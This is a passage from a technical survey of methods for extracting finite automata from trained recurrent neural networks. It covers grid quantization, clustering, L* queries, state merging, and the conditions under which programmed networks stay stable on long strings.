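| 4 | high | high | (0.88, 1.00) | 5 | 3 | accept |
| 5 | high | low | (1.00, 0.01) | 5 | 6 | reject |
| 6 | high | middle | (1.00, 0.55) | 5 | 6 | reject |

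The search never reaches the three cells in which x is in its middle third, and it ends with six states, two more than the language needs. Cells 1 and 3 are both accepting, and both lead to cell 2 on 0 and to cell 3 on 1, so minimization merges them. It merges cells 5 and 6 for the same reason. The four remaining states are A, B, C and D of the minimal automaton.

The extra cells exist because the second unit is always at 0.55 after a 1, so the state vector records the last symbol even where the language does not depend on it. The SRNs that Cleeremans's group trained on the Reber grammar kept similar traces of the path taken through the grammar.

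Minimization also makes it possible to compare automata. Giles's group found that before minimization every automaton seemed to be unique, even when two had the same number of states. After minimization, networks with different numbers of units and different starting weights often gave the same automaton. The group also extracted automata from a network with four state units while it was learning "no 000". The number of states started small, rose and then fell. Once the network had learned the language, the minimized automaton had four states at every q they plotted, although a larger q gave a larger automaton before minimization.

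### Where the grid goes wrong

At q = 2 the same hand-made network gives a wrong automaton. The only boundary is now at 0.5, so the y values 0.55 and 1.00 lie in the same half. A search that tries 0 before 1 finds four states, but the automaton rejects 100, which is in the language, and accepts 0001, which is not.

A search that tries 1 before 0 does worse. It reaches the cell with low x and high y through the vector (0.08, 0.55) and keeps this vector as the cell's representative. From this vector, both symbols lead back to the same cell, so the search ends with two accepting states. These merge into one, and the automaton accepts every string. Giles's group had noted that different branching orders could produce different automata.

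The order matters because a cell contains many vectors and the search follows only one of them. It treats that vector's successor as the successor of the whole cell, without checking the condition from the first section that each symbol maps every region into a single region.

A finer grid separates more vectors, but it can also make the automaton worse, because the network itself may be imperfect. The hand-made network accepts every string in the language and correctly rejects the other strings of up to eight symbols. After 000, however, each further 1 lowers x:

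| Number of 1s after 000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.519 |

Since y stays at 0.55, the network wrongly accepts 000111111. At q = 3 the search does not detect this decline. From the representative of cell 6, a 1 leads to x = 0.948, still in the high third, so the search records a transition from cell 6 to itself and discards the new vector. The automaton therefore correctly rejects 000111111, which the network accepts. If the search had kept the vector after the fifth 1 as the representative, the next 1 would have led out of the cell, and the automaton would have had a transition out of its dead state.

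Every q from 3 to 19 gives the correct automaton for this network. At q = 25 the intervals are 0.04 wide, and each value in the table lies in its own cell. The search then follows the decline to its end, and the extracted automaton accepts 000111111 as well.

The number of cells is another difficulty. With eight units there are 256 cells at q = 2 and a hundred million at q = 10. The search usually reaches only a small part of them, but it can still find far too many. If the vectors for one state straddle a boundary in five different units, that state can become as many as 32 cells. Minimization would remove these duplicates if they all led to equivalent cells, but in practice some of the representatives lie near the edge of a cluster and lead to cells that are not equivalent.

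In the experiment with the random ten-state automaton, Giles's group recovered the correct ten states at q = 2 from one of the networks with ten units, and at q = 2, 3 and 4 from the network with six. The other values of q all gave different automata, most of them with more than a hundred states even after minimization.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, objected that the grid doesn't scale to current networks, which have hundreds or thousands of hidden values, compared with eight in Omlin and Giles's. With a hundred units, even q = 2 gives about 10^30 cells. Later researchers mostly divided the space in other ways, for example by clustering the state vectors that a network visits.

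### Which automaton to believe

One network can give a different automaton for each q, so the researcher needs a way to choose. In 1991 Giles's group extracted automata from several networks, using several values of q and several branching orders. They grouped the automata that matched and chose the group that had few states and appeared most often. They called this an Occam's razor assumption, and it picked the right automaton for the unknown ten-state grammar. But the method requires training several networks, and it isn't obvious how to choose when one group has fewer states and another appears more often. They also considered choosing the automaton that did best on the training strings, but had little experience with this.

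In their 1996 paper on extraction, Omlin and Giles chose q mainly by testing the extracted automata on the training strings. Their rule needs only one network. It starts at q = 2 and raises q by one until the extracted automaton classifies every training string correctly.

They tested the rule on a random automaton with ten states. They trained 25 networks with eight state units on each of five training sets, 125 in all. They extracted automata at every q from 2 to 10 and compared the consistent ones with each other and with the network.

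With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 0.84% of the strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of strings of 100 symbols. The smallest consistent automata misclassified 0.01% of the shorter strings and 0.02% of the longer ones. There are 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, so the networks averaged about 550 errors on them and the automata about seven. An automaton with a wrong transition usually makes many errors, so an average this low probably means that most of the 25 automata were exactly right.

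The network's error was more than five times as high on the long strings, because small deviations in its state vectors can add up, as they do in the hand-made network after 000. An automaton has no such deviations, since each move ends exactly in a state. An automaton that does better than its network may or may not still be a good description of it.

### Why the first consistent automaton is usually a good choice

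Starting with the lowest q and raising it guards against two errors. When the grid is too coarse, vectors that should be separate share a cell, and the automaton tends to misclassify some training strings. For the hand-made network, both automata at q = 2 wrongly accept the string 0001, which rules them out. When the grid is too fine, the automaton begins to copy the network's defects. These often show only on strings longer than any in the training set, so the training strings do not rule the automaton out. The automaton at q = 25 fits every string of up to eight symbols, as does the one at q = 3, where the rule stops.

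A small q also tends to give a small automaton, which is less likely to fit the training strings by luck. An automaton that misclassifies a share e of all strings fits a random training sample of m strings with probability (1 − e)^m. For e = 6% and m = 1,000, this is about 10^−27. There are only about 10^23 possible ten-state tables, so it is very unlikely that any with an error of 6% or more fits the sample.

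With a hundred states there are about 10^430 possible tables. An automaton that is wrong on half of all strings has a probability of only about 10^−301 of fitting 1,000 strings, but with so many tables, huge numbers of bad automata could still fit. Consistency is therefore much stronger evidence for an automaton with ten states than for one with a hundred.

This estimate is crude because training strings are rarely a random sample, and because Omlin and Giles were choosing among nine automata from one trained network, not among all possible tables. The errors they measured were far below 6% because the network had already learned most of the language.

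The same calculation suggests that the rule should fail when the sample is small. If all 10^23 ten-state tables were wrong on half of all strings, about a hundred million of them would still fit a sample of 50. Omlin and Giles found such a failure in the networks trained on 50 strings, where the first consistent automaton was not the one that generalised best. A sample this small may not reveal that the coarse grid has wrongly joined two states. In the hand-made network, for example, the four-state automaton at q = 2 is consistent with a sample made up of 000 and all strings of up to two symbols, because the shortest string it gets wrong is 100. A larger q would separate the joined vectors, but the rule stops at q = 2.

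The rule also depends on the order in which automata are extracted, because it picks the smallest q rather than the fewest states. The smallest q usually gives the fewest states, but it may not, because a change in q moves all the boundaries at once. A boundary that fell between two clusters at q = 3 may cut through one of them at q = 4. When extraction takes little computation, it would be safer to try all the values of q and take the consistent automaton with the fewest states.

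### Exchange rates

An automaton extracted from a network trained on a random automaton could be compared with the original. Giles, Steve Lawrence and Ah Chung Tsoi also applied the method to exchange rates, where nobody knew whether there was a rule to find. In *Noisy Time Series Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks and Grammatical Inference* (2001), they tried to predict whether a currency would rise or fall on the next business day. An earlier version, *Rule Inference for Financial Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks* (1997), describes the system step by step.

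The data were the daily closing prices of the German mark, Japanese yen, Swiss franc, British pound and Canadian dollar against the US dollar from September 1973 to May 1987, 3,645 days in all. According to the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, past prices contain no usable information about the next one, and the best prediction is that the price will not change.

A finite automaton needs symbols, so the researchers first turned the prices into a string. They replaced each price by its change from the previous day and compressed the changes with a logarithm so that a few large jumps would not dominate. They then used a self-organizing map, which groups unlabelled data and arranges the groups so that neighbouring ones are similar, to sort the changes, or pairs of successive changes, into two to seven groups. Each group became one symbol. Using few symbols also filters out noise,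 since small differences between changes disappear.

An Elman network with five hidden units read the symbols and had one output for a rise and one for a fall. Exchange rates behave differently over the years, so the researchers trained each network on only 100 days and tested it on the next 30, then moved both periods forward by 30 days. They also balanced the numbers of rises and falls in training. As a control, they shuffled the correct answers in the test periods and scored the same networks against the shuffled answers.

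The best setting, seven symbols for pairs of changes, gave an error of 47.1%, compared with 50.2% on the shuffled answers. Across all twelve combinations of symbol number and grouping, the error ranged from 47.1% to 48.8%, compared with 49.7% to 50.5% for the shuffled versions. When the researchers kept only the 10–20% of predictions in which the network was most confident, the error fell to around 40%, while the error on the shuffled answers did not improve in this way.

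Each figure for the real data comes from 4,500 predictions. Guesses made by tossing a coin would typically land within about 0.75 percentage points of 50%, so 47.1% is unlikely to be luck. But it is the best of twelve settings, and the predictions are not independent, because the five currencies are all priced in US dollars and tend to move together. The consistency across settings is better evidence than the best figure alone. It is evidence that exchange rates were slightly predictable in these years, but the researchers did not test whether trading on the predictions would be profitable.

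They extracted automata at q = 5 from networks that used just two symbols, which turned out to stand for a rise and a fall. One automaton predicts a rise after every fall and a fall after every rise, which traders call mean reversion. A second also predicts a rise after a fall, but during a run of rises its prediction alternates between a rise and a fall. Two others resemble trend following. One of these predicts a rise after a rise and a fall after a fall, except that it still predicts a rise after the first fall.

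Such rules are easy to read, and Giles and colleagues introduced the method partly to answer the complaint that nobody can tell what a neural network is doing. It is harder to tell whether the rules are right. Omlin and Giles's way of choosing q cannot work on these data, because no small automaton will fit labels that even the best network gets wrong nearly half the time. The 1997 paper uses a fixed q of 5 and reports error rates for the networks but not for the automata. The sample automata also disagree, since mean reversion and trend following make opposite predictions. The disagreement could reflect real changes in the market between 100-day periods, or noise that each network fitted separately.

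The network's design raises another doubt about the extraction. At each step the network received the latest symbol and the two before it, because the delayed inputs made training easier. The same hidden vector and latest symbol can therefore lead to different next states, depending on the two earlier symbols, whereas an automaton's next state depends only on its current state and one symbol. The 1997 paper doesn't explain how the extraction dealt with this.

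The researchers were still willing to use the automata for prediction. A US patent on the system, *Method and apparatus for foreign exchange rate time series prediction and classification*, which goes back to an application from April 1996, shows a minimized automaton for the British pound and includes a module that makes predictions from the extracted rules.

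## Extracting an automaton by clustering, sampling or asking questions

The grid was the first of several ways to turn a trained network into an automaton. Jacobsson's *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2005) reviewed these methods and found that nearly all of them divide the space of state vectors into regions, run the network to see which region leads to which, build a machine from these transitions, and minimize it. The methods differ mainly in the first two steps.

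One of the two ways to run the network is a search, as in Giles's grid method. A search tries every symbol on one vector per region, so no region gets two successors for the same symbol. But some of these symbols would never occur at that point in a real string. When Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke ran a search in 2003 on a network that predicted Elman's stream of ba, dii and guuu, they got many states that the network never enters while reading the stream.

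The alternative is to run the network on a sample of strings and record every vector it produces. This keeps the extraction close to the strings of interest. However, some transitions may never occur in the sample, and two vectors in the same region may lead to different regions on the same symbol.

Jacobsson noticed that the papers seldom cited one another, and some groups seem to have arrived at similar methods independently. After the work of Giles's group and of Watrous and Kuhn, papers appeared by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), Manolios and Fanelli (1994), Alquézar and Sanfeliu (1994), Tiňo and Šajda (1995), Schellhammer and colleagues (1998), Tiňo and Vojtek (1998), and Vahed and Omlin (1999).

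| Method | How it forms regions | How it runs the network | What it does if a region has two successors for one symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giles and colleagues | equal intervals for each unit | search | cannot happen |
| Watrous and Kuhn | adjustable intervals for each unit | sampling | joins the two successors |
| Zeng, Goodman and Smyth | k-means clusters | search | cannot happen |
| Manolios and Fanelli | clusters from a random start | sampling | clusters again from a new start |
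| Alquézar and Sanfeliu | joins the closest vectors step by step | sampling, on the training strings | stops joining before a contradiction |
| Tiňo and Šajda | self-organizing map | sampling | removes transitions by a special procedure, which can fail |
| Schellhammer and colleagues | k-means clusters | sampling | keeps the more frequent one |
| Tiňo and Vojtek | self-organizing map | sampling | keeps both, with probabilities |
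| Vahed and Omlin | no regions | all strings up to some length | cannot happen |

### Clusters in place of a grid

K-means clustering puts the regions where the vectors are, whereas a grid can cut through a cluster. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres at random. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The number of regions is k however many units the network has, which removes the grid's worst problem, but the user has to guess k. After clustering, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth searched from the centres, although a centre is an average and the network may never produce that exact vector.

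Watrous and Kuhn divided each unit's range separately, as Giles's group did, but set the boundaries from the data. They made a histogram of each hidden unit's activations over a set of strings and put a boundary halfway between neighbouring peaks. They then went through the strings and filled in a transition table. If the same state and symbol led to two different states, they moved or removed boundaries to merge the two, then started again. If a state was marked both accept and reject, they added or moved a boundary to divide it. Jacobsson found the dividing step vaguely described and suspected that it needed a person's help.

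They extracted a correct automaton from every network that had classified all strings up to length 10 correctly. For "no 000" they found boundaries that gave the minimal four-state automaton directly. One network for language 1 classified only 67% of the strings correctly, but the only error in its automaton was one state wrongly labelled as accepting or rejecting. Another network for language 1 wrongly rejected runs of nine and ten 1s, and its automaton reproduced this error by accepting only shorter runs.

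Alquézar and Sanfeliu avoided choosing the number of regions in advance. They arranged the training strings in a prefix tree, which has one node for every beginning of a training string, and attached to each node the network's state vector at that point. Their program repeatedly merged the two closest nodes until another merger would have contradicted the training strings. This check matters because vectors that lie close together can stand for different states, as happened with the embedded Reber grammar. The finished machine could also output "unknown". In tests on at least fifteen regular languages, the extracted machines did better on average than the networks they came from.

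### When a region has two successors

The hand-made network for "no 000" from the previous section shows how a conflict arises. Suppose we cut each unit's range in half. The region with low x and high y then contains (0.00, 1.00), the vector after a single 0, and (0.08, 0.55), the vector after a 1. When the network reads a 0, the first vector moves to (0.88, 1.00), in a different region, while the second moves to (0.10, 0.99) and stays in the same region. The region has two successors on 0 because it contains vectors from both state A and state B.

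Schellhammer and his colleagues extracted a machine from an Elman network trained on natural language. They counted the conflicting transitions and discarded the rarer one. (Where a transition never occurred in the sample, they added one to a special "rescue" state.) In the example, this majority rule fails because A occurs nearly twice as often as B in random strings that have not yet contained 000. The automaton therefore stays in the region on a 0, and since a 1 also leads back to the region, it accepts every string. The discarded transitions, about a third of the total, were needed to count the zeros.

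Tiňo and Vojtek would keep both successors, with probabilities of roughly two thirds and one third. This loses less information, but the resulting machine no longer definitely accepts or rejects 000. Watrous and Kuhn's first rule would join the two successors, putting the vector after 00 in the same state as the others. The next 0 would then lead to both accepted and rejected strings, so they would have to divide the state again. Dividing the original region somewhere between y = 0.55 and y = 1.00 solves the problem here.

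The majority rule does much better when there are more clusters than states. Wang and colleagues tested it with k-means in 2017. For each Tomita language, they trained ten second-order networks from different random starting states and extracted an automaton from each at every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 automata per language. An extraction succeeded only if the automaton correctly classified every test string, which ranged from 3 to 15 symbols long. All 130 extractions succeeded for language 1, half for language 3, and three quarters on average across the languages.

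For every language except 1 and 2, automata extracted with k below 8 had poor accuracy, although no Tomita language needs more than five states. Extra clusters help because each one is more likely to contain vectors from only one state, and minimization merges the duplicate states. Network size also mattered. For language 3, networks with 8 hidden units gave no correct automaton at any k from 6 to 20, and networks with 9 or 10 units gave one only when k was above 12.

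Clustering did not produce a correct automaton when the network had not learned the language. After 630 epochs of training on language 5, the network and the automaton extracted from it each made almost 8,000 errors on 100,000 long strings. After ten more epochs, neither made any errors.

### Splitting regions only where the network's behaviour requires it

K-means groups vectors by distance, but extracting an automaton requires grouping them by what the network does next. Jacobsson argued in his review that extraction needed its own clustering method. His doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), provides one called CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor).

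CrySSMEx begins with a sample of the network's state vectors, inputs and outputs, and puts all the vectors in one region. In each round it counts how often each region produces each output and leads to each other region. If a region's output is uncertain, it splits the region by output. If only the next region is uncertain, it splits by next region. When several input symbols lead to uncertain results, it uses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It also merges regions that the sample does not distinguish. It stops when every transition has only one outcome.

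Applied to the hand-made network, with every string of up to eight symbols as the sample, the method takes three rounds:

1. The single region contains both accepted and rejected vectors, so it splits into two regions.
2. In the accepting region, a 0 leads sometimes to the rejecting region and sometimes not. The vectors for state C, which do lead there, become a region of their own.
3. In what remains of the accepting region, a 0 leads sometimes to C and sometimes not, so B separates from A.

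The four regions are the states of the minimal automaton, and they separate in the same order as in the minimization procedure in the first section. The grid at q = 3 needed six cells. If the sample had included 000111111, which this network wrongly accepts, CrySSMEx would have kept splitting regions to reproduce the error. Jacobsson intended this because he wanted a tool for diagnosing networks. He compared a method that hides their mistakes to a medical instrument that shows a sick patient as healthy.

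CrySSMEx finished in three rounds with three states on a network that predicted Elman's stream of ba, dii and guuu. Jacobsson also tried it on an untrained network with 1,000 state units and random weights between −0.01 and 0.01, recording only whether the output rose, fell or stayed the same. The method produced a 19-state machine that matched the network on all 10,000 recorded inputs. This was an easy case despite the network's size, because with such small weights, early inputs soon stop affecting the network's state. With larger random weights, the number of states sometimes seemed to grow without end. With small samples, the method could also get stuck in a loop, undoing its own splits.

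Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant to a trained network in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. The network had 1,000 recurrent units and predicted the next word of sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The sample was 200 such sentences, and the output was the class of the predicted word. The second machine in the sequence had five states and could not keep track of whether the first noun was singular or plural, although the network made no errors on these sentences. The third had seven states. The early machines are therefore simplified models, and a user can stop at any point and trade accuracy for a machine small enough to read.

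### Using only the network's verdicts

Vahed and Omlin ran a trained network on every string up to some length. They gave the strings and the network's accept-or-reject outputs, but not its state vectors, to Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm, which quickly finds the smallest automaton consistent with such a complete sample. They reported that it returned the correct automaton more often than clustering did, but tested it on only one randomly generated ten-state automaton. For "no 000", the 63 strings of up to five symbols are enough to determine every transition, but with an alphabet of 26 letters there are almost 12 million strings of length five alone.

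An algorithm can learn from far fewer strings if it chooses which ones to have labeled. Dana Angluin published such an algorithm, L\*, in 1987. It uses membership queries to check whether particular strings are in the language, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed sample is NP-hard, but with these answers L\* finds the minimal automaton in time polynomial in its size and the length of the longest counterexample.

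Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network to answer L\*'s queries. L\* learns the language the network accepts, which may not be the one the network was meant to learn.

Membership queries only require running the network. Suppose it has learned "no 000". L\* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. If the equivalence query returns the counterexample 000, L\* then covers 000, its beginnings (the empty string, 0 and 00), and each of these four strings followed by one more symbol.

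It then looks for continuations that separate these strings and finds the two from the first section, 0 and 00. L\* asks the network about every combination:

| String | Verdict | Verdict after adding 0 | Verdict after adding 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |
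| 1 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 01 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 001 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0000 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 0001 | reject | reject | reject | D |

There are four different rows, so the automaton has four states. The rows also give the transitions. For example, 001 has the same row as the empty string, so a 1 leads from C to A. The result is the minimal automaton, and L\* needed the network to classify only 19 different strings.

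### Finding a counterexample

An equivalence query is much harder to answer, because no one can run a network on infinitely many strings. Testing random strings can miss a rare error. The hand-made network misclassifies only one of the 512 strings of length nine, 000111111, so a test of a hundred random strings of that length would miss the error about four times out of five. Longer random strings would reveal it sooner.

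Weiss and her co-authors instead compare the automaton from L\* with a second one, built by partitioning the state vectors. The partition starts as a single region. Their program explores both automata in parallel from their start states and runs the network on the strings it reaches. If the network and the L\* automaton classify a string differently, the program returns it as a counterexample.

A conflict also occurs when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L\* automaton. Either the region is too coarse or the L\* automaton is wrong. The program finds a continuation that is accepted from one state and rejected from the other, adds it to both strings, and runs the network on the extended strings. If the network and the L\* automaton classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the program splits the region using a support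 vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side.

Suppose the program checks the four-state automaton against the hand-made network. The empty string and 0 fall in the same region, but they take the automaton to different states, A and B. The continuation 00 separates these states, and the network agrees with the automaton, accepting 00 and rejecting 000. The automaton is therefore right to keep A and B separate, and the region must be split. The same thing happens with four more pairs of strings: 0 and 1, 0 and 00, the empty string and 000, and 1 and 0001. If each boundary runs halfway between the vectors it separates, the final partition has six regions and no conflicts, and the program accepts the automaton.

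But the network and the automaton disagree on 000111111. The program found the vector after 00011 in the same region as the vector after 0001 and did not follow it further, as also happened in the grid search at q = 3. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that the network agrees with them. The first proposal in the example, a one-state automaton that accepts everything, raises another problem. With only one region, their published procedure checks just the empty string, 0 and 1 and finds no conflict. Giving L\* a rejected string from the training set avoids this.

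This method improves on a fixed partition because the program splits a region only when it has found two strings in it that the network treats differently. Each split adds one region, however many units the network has, so the method can handle GRUs and LSTMs, the recurrent networks in common use at the time. Each state of the final automaton also reflects a difference in which strings the network accepts, so the automaton is complicated only if the network's behaviour is.

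A small error by the network can make the extracted automaton much larger. If a network that has learned "no 000" also accepts 000 and 1000, as one of Watrous and Kuhn's did, the minimal automaton for its language has nine states instead of four, because it needs extra states to track whether the string could still be one of the two exceptions. For some of Weiss's networks, the extracted automata grew past 30,000 states. She and her co-authors therefore limited time and size and kept the last automaton that L\* had proposed, which they say still matched the network well. They also always gave L\* the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it more accurate on new strings.

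Their most important finding was that some networks with 100% accuracy on both the training and the test strings had not learned the intended language. The extraction produced strings, found in neither set, that these networks misclassified. A counterexample in L\* is only a disagreement between the network and the current automaton. It shows an error in the network only if someone knows the right answer, as Weiss and her colleagues did because they had chosen the languages. For a network trained on a task without an exact rule, a person would have to judge each counterexample.

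### Comparing the methods

Jacobsson complained in 2005 that researchers had hardly ever compared extraction methods. He knew of only one experimental comparison, by Vahed and Omlin. He also found that the original grid method was still the most widely used, and that nobody knew whether the newer ones were better. Later papers are not much easier to compare, because each group trained its own networks and defined success in its own way. Wang and his colleagues, for example, compared automata with the networks they came from but did not test k-means against another method.

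Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, returned to merging nodes in a prefix tree. They object that L\* needs equivalence queries that take a lot of computation and that k-means needs the number of clusters in advance. Their method labels every node of the tree with the network's classification instead of the correct one. It merges two nodes if their labels agree and the cosine between their state vectors is close to 1, then minimizes the resulting automaton.

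The cosine test is justified when a network's units are all close to their extreme values, −1 or 1. Two different vectors of d such values differ in at least one sign, so their cosine is at most 1 − 2/d. Any pair with a higher cosine must represent the same state.

They say that the check on verdicts keeps the automaton consistent with the network on the sample, but this check alone is not enough. The network for "no 000" accepts both 0 and 00, so the check would allow the program to merge their nodes. A 0 would then lead from the merged node both back to itself and to the node for 000. This would give the automaton an accepting path for 000, which the network rejects. The method therefore relies on a strict similarity test, which works because nearly identical vectors have nearly identical successors.

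Merrill and Tsilivis report that they extracted faithful automata from simple recurrent networks for all seven Tomita languages. Extraction worked better with more strings and, to their surprise, when they kept training after the network had learned its language perfectly. They found that the extra training compresses the network's state space, which makes it easier to tell which nodes to merge.

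TAYSIR, a 2023 competition, gave all entrants the same trained networks from which to extract simpler models. Some were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer processes the whole string at once instead of passing a fixed-size state vector from one symbol to the next, so it has no direct equivalent of the space that these methods divide into regions. L\*'s membership queries still work, because they use only the network's verdict on each string, but the counterexamples have to come from another source, such as random sampling.

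## Testing whether the learned states hold on long strings

All the extraction methods treat a cluster of state vectors as a state of an automaton. This is justified only if the clusters stay separate on strings of any length, but small deviations in a network's state vectors can add up. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) reports that researchers in the 1990s repeatedly found clear clusters on strings about as long as the training strings. On longer strings the clusters blurred and finally merged, and the networks began to give wrong answers. Researchers called this instability.

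In Omlin and Giles's extraction study, the networks' error was several times higher at length 100 than on short strings, but no higher at length 1,000 than at length 100. Most of the error therefore seems to arise within the first hundred symbols.

### A drift that short strings miss

The programmed network for "no 000", which has one unit per state, weights of +H or −H and biases of −H/2, shows how a state can look sound for a long time and then fail. Set H to 6 and let the network read 000 followed by a run of 1s. D's unit should stay on and A's unit should stay off. But a 1 leads to A from A, B and C, so A's unit adds up the small leftover activations of all three units, including its own, through weights of +6:

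| Number of 1s after 000 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of A's unit | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Around the tenth 1, the activation of A's unit rises by less than 0.01 per symbol and seems to have settled. By the 25th, it has passed 0.5, and the network is in states A and D at once. With H = 6.1, the activation takes about 150 ones to pass 0.5. With H = 6.2, it never does, because it settles near 0.15, and with H = 8 it settles near 0.03.

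The network still rejects all these strings because D's unit also stays on. Its signal roughly cancels A's at the output unit, and the bias of −H/2 then keeps the output low. Checking only whether the network accepts or rejects each string would therefore miss the error. In a language without a dead state, the same error could lead the network to accept strings it should reject.

Random strings would not reveal the drift either. In a thousand random strings of length 1,000, the chance that at least one contains 25 ones in a row is between 1% and 2%. A better test repeats a short block many times. For "no 000", the blocks 1, 01 and 001 each lead from A back to A, and any block leads from D back to D. After a hundred repetitions, the tester can append the continuations that tell the states apart, 0 and 00, and compare the network's classifications with the automaton's. Each repetition applies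 the same map to the state vector, so the vector usually approaches an attractor of that map, and a hundred repetitions are normally enough to see where the attractor lies. Watrous and Kuhn's string of a hundred 1s was a test of this kind, and one of their two networks for language 1 failed it.

It also helps to record the state vectors during the test and check that each one still lies in the region for its state. Another test adds a small random number to every unit after each symbol, which shows how close the vectors are to the edges of their regions.

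Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks only on short strings and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks often classified every test string correctly.

### How strong the weights must be

In their 1996 article on programmed networks, Omlin and Giles asked how large H must be to rule out drift on strings of any length. They started with a single unit that feeds itself through a weight of H and has a bias of −H/2. Its activation x changes at each step to

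h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2))

This is the one-unit map from the first section, with H as the weight. Up to H = 4 its only fixed point is 0.5, and every starting value ends up there. Above H = 4 the curve is steeper at 0.5 than the line h(x) = x but stays between 0 and 1, so it crosses the line twice more. These two crossings are attractors, at about 0.07 and 0.93 for H = 6 and about 0.02 and 0.98 for H = 8.

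The low attractor limits how large a leftover activation can become. Every unit except the start state's begins at 0, and because h is increasing, a unit that begins below the low attractor can approach it but never pass it.

The leftover activations matter in two places. The first is the output unit, which has a weight of +H or −H from every state unit. If φ is the low attractor, the current state's unit is at 1 − φ or above, and the other n − 1 state units each have a leftover activation of at most φ. Even if these all push the output unit the wrong way, the network still classifies the string correctly when (n − 1)φ < (1 − φ) − 1/2, or n < 1/(2φ). This allows 7 states at H = 6 and 23 at H = 8, while a hundred states would need an H of about 10.7. The required H grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because φ shrinks roughly like e^(−H/2).

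The second place is the state units themselves, where leftovers can increase one another, as they did in A's unit. What counts here is the fan-in D, the largest number of states from which one symbol leads to the same next state. If D leftovers feed each unit, the worst case follows

x = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2Dx)/2))

A low attractor exists only if this equation has a solution near 0. At the smallest H that allows one, the curve just touches the line, so it has a slope of exactly 1 at that point. The two conditions together give

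H = 2/(1 − x) + 2 ln((1 − x)/x), D = 1/(H x (1 − x))

Choosing a value of x gives a pair of H and D, and solving for whole numbers of D gives the thresholds:

| Fan-in D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H must exceed | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 16.9 |

For a fan-in of 1, the leftovers require only H > 4, but the high signals require a larger H. A unit that has to switch on receives the current state's high signal through a weight of +H and, in the worst case, its own leftover through a weight of −H. For the high signal to persist indefinitely, H must exceed about 6.0. For a fan-in of 2 or more, the leftovers determine the minimum H.

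In "no 000", a 1 leads to A from three states, so the fan-in is 3 and H = 8.4 is enough for strings of any length. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. H = 8 also works in practice because, on a 1, the units for B and C receive only their biases and their own inhibition, so only A's leftover activation feeds back into itself.

The theorem in the 1996 article adds a further condition that mistakenly compares a unit's total input with the middle fixed point, which is a value of the unit's activation. The two earlier reports make a similar mistake by requiring a total input of at most 1/2, when an activation of at most 0.5 requires a total input of at most 0. The thresholds above avoid the problem because they depend only on whether the low and high attractors exist.

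Carrasco and colleagues reached the same equation for the leftovers without analysing fixed points. They divided each unit's range into a low interval, a high interval and a forbidden interval between them, as engineers do for digital circuits. They then looked for values of H that guarantee that low and high signals produce only low and high signals. The argument works for any activation function that is continuous, strictly increasing, positive and bounded, and they also applied it to first-order networks such as Elman's. They wanted the smallest safe H because they hoped to train programmed networks further, and very large weights would have left almost no gradient.

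### Tests on automata with up to a thousand states

Omlin and Giles programmed a randomly generated automaton with 100 states into a network with 101 units. They raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and tested each version on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000. The error was high at small H, fell steeply between 5 and 6, and was zero for every H above 6.3.

Omlin and Giles (1994) repeated the test with 10 and 1,000 states in a second report, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the errors disappeared at about 6.0 and 6.1. The size of the automaton hardly seemed to matter. Their worst-case calculations for the 100-state network had given 10.4 in one report and 13.8 in the other.

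The gap is not surprising for the state units. In a random automaton, each state has on average one incoming transition per symbol. A few states have a fan-in of four or five, but a string seldom keeps applying the transitions that make their leftovers grow. The small network for "no 000" also became stable between H = 6.1 and H = 6.2.

To find automata that behave more like the worst case, Omlin and Giles took ten random automata with 100 states and redirected their transitions on the symbol 0 to a single state, 5% of the states at a time. The smallest H at which the network classified 100 strings of length 100 correctly generally increased with the fan-in, until about three quarters of the states led to the chosen one. It then fell, which they attributed to the automaton becoming degenerate.

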